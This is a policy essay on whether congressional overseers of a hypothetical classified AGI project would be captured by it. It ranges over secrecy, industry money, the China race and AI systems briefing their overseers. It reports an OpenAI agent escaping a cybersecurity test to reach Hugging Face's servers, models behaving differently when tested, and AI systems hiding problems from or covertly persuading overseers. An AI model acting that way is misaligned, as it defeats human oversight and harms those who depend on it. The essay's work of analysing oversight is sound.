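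The evidence that secrecy turns more overseers into champions is weak. Committees on farming and defense have had plenty of champions without it, and the atomic energy committee kept promoting civilian reactors after much of the secrecy had ended. Secrecy might still have an effect if overseers trust secret documents or hear little outside criticism, but nobody has measured that effect on legislators.

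It is much clearer that secrecy hides champions. Reporters can track any committee member's finances. Responsible Statecraft counted seven House Armed Services members who broke the law on reporting stock trades in 2026. But reporters can't count how many members of a cleared committee asked whether a program worked. Secrecy hides critics too, so the public record could make a committee look more or less friendly to a program than it is.

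Whether secrecy makes support last longer depends on why people support the program. The telephone records program ran under secret court orders for seven years before the leak, and Congress ended the bulk collection two years afterward. That suggests secrecy can prolong support that would not survive public debate. But Congress renewed Section 702 in 2018 and 2024, after the public had learned much about it. Congress has always debated farm subsidies in the open, and they have had champions there since 1933.

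## Applying the theory to a classified AGI effort

As of early December 2026, no government had publicly confirmed a classified effort to build AGI. That is weak evidence that none exists, since newspapers in 1944 printed almost nothing about the atomic bomb project.

The closest publicly known program to a classified AGI effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, supercomputers and the national laboratories. Huxiu's Chinese-language article *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) reports that American officials compare the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. But the Department of Energy publicly announced the 278 projects it chose in July 2026 from more than 5,000 applications, and universities lead 168 of them. The aim is scientific discovery in fields such as nuclear energy and new materials.

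Some officials have wanted an AI program closer to the original Manhattan Project. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes a 2024 report to Congress in which a commission on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI.

### What the public can still see

In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) explains that this is the president's new term for AI in general, so the name need not refer to a project to build superhuman AI. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the task force will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as AI companies. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, also helps lead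 it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

The task force adopted a charter on October 15 that gives it 120 days, or until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that at its first meeting the task force asked the president's science advisers to study AI risks and did not discuss new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, will build a system for AI companies to warn the government about hacks and other incidents.

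In June Trump also said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, days after Senator Bernie Sanders had made a similar argument (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly floating a 5 percent government stake in each leading AI company (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). By October Trump was saying only "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

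Some of the government's AI policy is already secret. In September Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, complained that officials had not published their framework for testing powerful models before release. *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026) reports that he wanted officials to brief all senators in a classified session. Such a briefing would reach far more people than a cleared committee, but the senators could not discuss it with outside experts afterwards. Two Democratic senators knew that a regulatory framework existed, so in October they were able to ask how much industry had influenced it, even though the administration had still not released it, according to Gold (2026) in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

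Several legislators want a new committee on AI. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee in September (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado, in a letter to his party's leaders, suggested one that would keep a "constant spotlight on AI" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper 2026). *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press 2026) describes Senate Democrats debating how to set limits on AI quickly. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wants a committee with members from both chambers to deal with the danger of AI that automates AI research (*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*).

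The proposal closest to the atomic model comes from Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA analyst. On December 7, Slotkin (2026) called for a Joint Committee on AI with power over both legislation and oversight, "just as we did with nuclear energy in the 1940s". She presented this as a way to restrain the industry, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy used the same powers mostly to demand more bombs and reactors.

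After the Democrats' victories in November, their committee chairs will also be able to issue subpoenas from January 3, 2027. Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026) tracks the investigations that members have promised, including some into the industry's ties to the White House. A classified effort would escape much of this scrutiny, because reporters and most members of Congress would not know what to ask about.

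### An early map of industry influence

The best early study of capture in American AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande. They asked 17 AI policy experts how companies influence policy and which results would count as capture. The experts worried mostly about missing or weak regulation, or rules that put too much weight on some goals. This is close to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

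| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or shaping which problems the government considers | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, or influence over researchers | 10 |
| Information management, or controlling what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The counts reflect what experts noticed in 2024, when most AI policy was public, not how well any channel works. The ranking of channels would probably change in a classified effort. Companies could not use the press to influence a debate it didn't know about, while information management and status would matter more because overseers would have few other sources of information.

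Evidence since then of the industry's power is mixed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws that several large technology companies had wanted. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. After losing the open vote, the companies got part of what they wanted from the executive branch, which would also run a classified AGI effort.

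### A few very rich suppliers

Only a handful of companies can currently build the most advanced models, so a classified effort would probably depend on one or more of them. These companies are worth far more than the contractors the intelligence committees usually deal with. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, in November 2026. A contractor with that much at stake could have a very large G in the reporting condition, r ≥ t·G.

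AI companies and their investors also began spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that favors light regulation, started in August 2025 with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and raised about $125 million that year. Wooten and Claypool counted about $10 million in defense industry donations to members of the congressional defense committees. The two figures measure different things, because Leading the Future spends its money independently and can concentrate it on a few races.

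In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want more safeguards on AI. Legislators who favour regulation can therefore find rich allies within the industry, whereas Stigler expected firms in a concentrated industry to want roughly the same thing. A classified effort could end this rivalry. If two companies that disagree about regulation held large secret contracts, both would want Congress to keep funding those contracts. A company excluded from the program would have the opposite interest and might complain to the committee, as losing contractors sometimes do.

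Government ownership would add a financial interest. A 5 percent stake in a company worth $1.75 trillion would be worth $87.5 billion. If a safety condition cut the company's value by a tenth, the government's stake would lose $8.75 billion. No legislator would personally lose that money, so the effect on a cleared committee might be small. It would be larger if the government paid the profits to citizens, as some supporters of public ownership want. Voters would then notice smaller payments but might not know about the danger the safety condition was meant to prevent.

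### Opaque technology and nervous insiders

Nobody can yet predict everything an advanced model will do by examining its internal numbers. Developers rely largely on tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises one. Kokotajlo (2026) warned a Senate subcommittee in public testimony (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*) that this will soon make evaluations almost useless for predicting how AI systems behave in new situations. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs a small research nonprofit, has long warned about these risks, and other researchers are more hopeful about testing. If he is right, registering tests in advance and demanding the results would help a committee less in overseeing an AI system than in overseeing a missile.

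AI also changes much faster than Congress reviews budgets. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that the length of software tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. The intelligence agencies of Sturtevant's time took eighteen months to prepare a budget. At the rate METR reported, task length would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. A committee could approve money for one system and find the program running a very different one by the time the money arrived.

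Overseers would therefore need insiders to tell them about problems between reviews, and recent events suggest that this is difficult even in a company that the public can watch. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of its policies on handling sensitive information, and the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

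Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because they haven't seen the evidence behind OpenAI's decision. Any company that builds powerful AI has good reasons to protect some information. Whatever the reason for the firings, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators, which the three researchers wrote that they feared. The researchers could at least put their case to reporters. An employee of a classified effort who did the same might go to prison, and the committee might hear only the program's account of why the employee left.

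Outside victims can also raise an alarm. *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts how an OpenAI agent broke out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and reached the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident within the month. According to Kokotajlo, OpenAI then let METR investigate only one of several incidents and gave it six days on the premises. A classified system on an isolated network might misbehave in the same way without reaching anyone outside, so overseers could infer very little from a year without reported incidents.

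### Kwak's conditions applied

The table rates a classified AGI effort on Kwak's five conditions for cultural capture. The ratings are judgements, since the effort is hypothetical and its overseers are unknown.

| Condition | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between overseers and the people they oversee | Medium | Some likely overseers have worked in technology, finance or intelligence, but most legislators have not |
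| A social purpose that overseers can share | High | Members could believe that they were protecting the country from China and from unsafe AI |
| High status of the people overseen | Medium to high | The program would employ celebrated scientists, but most Americans distrust AI company leaders |
| Many social ties | Medium, probably rising | Executives already meet senior officials and legislators, and secrecy would narrow the circle |
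| Technical complexity | Very high | Even the developers do not fully understand their systems |

Similarity is easiest to see in the executive branch. Scott Kupor, one leader of the Super Intelligence Force, is a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael was a senior executive at Uber. Their experience may help them question companies, but it also gives them friends in the industry and some of its habits of thought. In the Senate, Mark Warner made a fortune investing in telecommunications before entering politics. In July 2026 he arranged to meet Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his spokesperson would not disclose the agenda, according to Stanciuc. Private meetings like these are a normal part of a senator's work, but they would matter more if members could discuss the program only with the people running it.

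In AI, both developers and their critics can have high status. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shared the Nobel Prize in chemistry in 2024. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the physics prize that year, left Google in 2023 and has warned about the dangers of AI since. A legislator in an open hearing can hear one laureate contradict the other, but in a closed session the program decides which of them has the clearance to take part.

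A shared purpose could also make overseers less critical. A member who joined the committee to keep AI safe could come to believe that AI will be safest if the government builds it first, and then see each request from the program as a way to make AI safer.

### The race with China

The belief that America must beat China is already common in open hearings. In June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead* (transcript, 2025). Gibbons quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

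Some people think coming second would be disastrous because AI could soon do AI research. The first country to automate that research might improve its systems so quickly that a lead of a few months would become permanent. This makes any delay look extremely dangerous.

The invented example of a safety review shows what the belief can do to an overseer's reasoning. There, finishing second cost 1,000, an undetected fault also cost 1,000, and the review was worthwhile if the chance of a fault was above 20 percent. Suppose officials persuade the committee that finishing second would really cost 10,000. The cost of delay rises from 120 to 1,020, and the threshold becomes

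1,020 / (0.6 × 1,000) = 1.7

or 170 percent. Since no probability can exceed 100 percent, the committee should approve the test even if it is certain that the design has a fault.

But many who expect AGI to be decisive also think that losing control of it could be a catastrophe. If the loss from an undetected fault is also set at 10,000, the threshold is 1,020 / (0.6 × 10,000), or 17 percent, slightly lower than before. The race argument is overwhelming only if the overseer raises the stakes of losing the race without also raising the stakes of an accident. A program with a deadline has a reason to encourage that mistake, although its officials may make it sincerely.

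The claim about China's progress is easier to check than claims about Soviet progress were in 1949, because Chinese companies publish capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are some months behind the leading American models. China could have a secret project that is further ahead, but the published models give a committee some evidence from outside the program.

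If a classified AGI effort were under the director of national intelligence, the same office could help run the program, estimate how close China was to AGI, and influence who saw the estimate. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by asking analysts outside that chain of command for a separate estimate.

### When the program's AI explains the program

Overseers of a classified AGI effort might depend on the AI itself to brief them, whereas overseers of earlier secret programs depended on humans. Kokotajlo compares the people in charge of an automated AI company to a board of directors whose employees are all AIs, and expects them to rely on "AI-generated explanations". He quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam as saying he barely looks at raw code any more. If the program's own engineers use AI to understand their work, an oversight committee with a few staff will probably use it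 too.

A cleared AI system could help the committee by searching millions of pages, explaining technical terms at any hour and finding a contradiction between two budgets. It could greatly reduce the overload that Wagner describes. But if the program trains the system and chooses what it can read, the committee will understand more of the program's account and may be no better able to challenge it.

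AI can also be very persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An AI could advocate for the program to its overseers more persuasively than any general or physicist who has briefed Congress.

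A system that slanted its answers might change opinions less than one that argued openly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after one openly persuasive conversation. Legislators may be easier to influence about a secret program, because they have fewer existing opinions about it and won't hear the other side on the news. They may also be exposed to the system for longer, since they may serve on the committee for years. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility on legislators.

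Capture requires intent, so it covers only some of the ways an AI system could mislead the committee. Officials who train a system to make the program look good are trying to influence the committee. But if the system hides a problem for reasons that nobody intended, the people in the program have not captured the committee, and they may have been misled as well.

Automation could also leave fewer people who might report a problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each employee who knows about a serious problem has an independent 1 percent chance of telling the committee within a year. If 300 employees know, the chance that at least one will speak up is 95 percent. If AI does most of the work and only 30 know, the chance falls to 26 percent. By comparison, the atomic bomb project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, though most did not know its purpose.

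A committee could ask a second AI system, from a developer outside the program, to check the first one's explanations. Suppose the program's system fails to mention 20 of every 100 serious problems and the outside system misses half of all problems. If their failures are unrelated, the committee will miss only 10. If the outside system misses those same 20, the committee will still miss all of them. Systems trained on similar data may well miss the same problems, so a second AI system would be a useful addition to human experts but a poor replacement for them.

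### Why there might be less capture than in the atomic case

In 1946 almost everyone who understood atomic energy well had worked for the government. Today more than a billion people use AI, and thousands of researchers in companies, universities and nonprofits understand how it works. The committee could therefore hire experts who had never worked for the program. It could also run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending secrets to a company, although security officers might object to a Chinese model.

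This advantage would shrink if the program pulled ahead of the public models. At the rate of progress METR has measured, a classified system six months ahead could handle tasks about three times as long as those models can. One two years ahead could handle tasks about a hundred times as long, and outside experts might understand it little better than the committee did.

The public is also less friendly to AI than it was to civilian nuclear power in the 1950s. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74 percent distrusted the leaders of AI companies. More than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

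Many legislators share these doubts. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressing for a vote on their AI bill. *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026) reports that Todd Young, another Republican senator, asked the administration for formal talks between the National Security Council and AI developers about the threats. Slotkin wants an immediate pause on advanced AI development, according to *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026). If critics like these took seats on a cleared committee, it would start out much more sceptical than McMahon's did.

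The AI industry has itself asked for regulation. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) argues that companies do not normally warn that their own products could cause catastrophic harm, and that AI companies' warnings should end the debate over whether government needs to act. Baird proposes a bipartisan commission with public and private members. The warnings are some evidence against ordinary corrosive capture, but companies can ask for regulation and still influence what it contains.

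Fear of a technology does not guarantee sceptical overseers either. Many Americans feared the atomic bomb in 1946, and after the Soviet test that fear became a reason to build more bombs. Fear of AI could similarly turn into support for a government project if officials presented it as the safe alternative to China and to reckless companies. A senator who distrusts AI companies might still trust the armed forces or the national laboratories. Luján's state contains Los Alamos and Sandia, which could expect work from a government AI project, so even a committee proposed for the sake of regulation might attract members with local reasons to support such a project.

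The nuclear comparison is also limited because nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release, after which anyone can use the technology and some people will misuse it. Gibbons thinks officials need more time to deal with such threats than a race to build AGI would give them. Gibbons argues that the comparison does usefully draw attention to the danger of letting one person make an enormous decision, whether a president ordering a nuclear attack or a chief executive releasing a model.

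Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raise a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rivals to try to sabotage an American project that might give the United States permanent dominance. If they are right, the project would be hard to keep secret and might be partly causing the race. The analogy can therefore mislead overseers about both the technology and the adversary. It is a more reliable guide to how a small committee behaves when it alone has access to something it considers vital.

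### Features that would raise or lower the risk

Whether outsiders could debate a classified AGI project would depend on what the government classified. It has good reasons to hide a model's weights (the numbers that would let a thief copy it) and to restrict details of dangerous cyber capabilities. If it hid only these, outsiders could still debate whether the project should exist, what it should cost and when it should stop. If it also hid the project's existence, nobody outside the program and the committee could do so.

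The committee's design matters nearly as much. A joint committee on AI could have the large staff and strong right to information that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had, without its near-monopoly on legislation. Oversight would be safer if other committees could still hold hearings and cut the budget, and if the joint committee's members stayed out of the program's decisions so that they could criticize those decisions later. Party leaders could give some seats to known sceptics and avoid filling the rest with members whose states stood to gain from the program.

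Members would also need facts that the program had not selected, which they could get from an outside AI system, technical staff who ran their own tests, and resident evaluators who reported directly to the committee. Employees would need a legal right to approach the committee without permission, and protection that took effect before the program could dismiss them. Some useful measurements are fairly simple. Kokotajlo cites estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend about half of their computing power on AI research and development, and suggests that a fall to 10 percent would significantly slow the race. A committee could require the program to report its own share and have auditors check the figure against the computers' records.

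The risk of capture would rise if the government relied on one contractor or had a financial stake in that contractor's success. Several contractors would give the committee rival accounts, but only if they could complain about one another without losing their work.

Overseers of a classified AGI project might be no more prone to capture than the committees that oversee ordinary weapons programs if the government acknowledged the project, several committees shared its oversight, and the overseers had their own tests and protected sources. The risk would be much higher if the project's existence were secret and it had one main contractor and one oversight committee, which learned about it from the program's own AI. The overseers would then be more likely than not to become the project's champions, including some who had joined the committee as critics of the AI industry.
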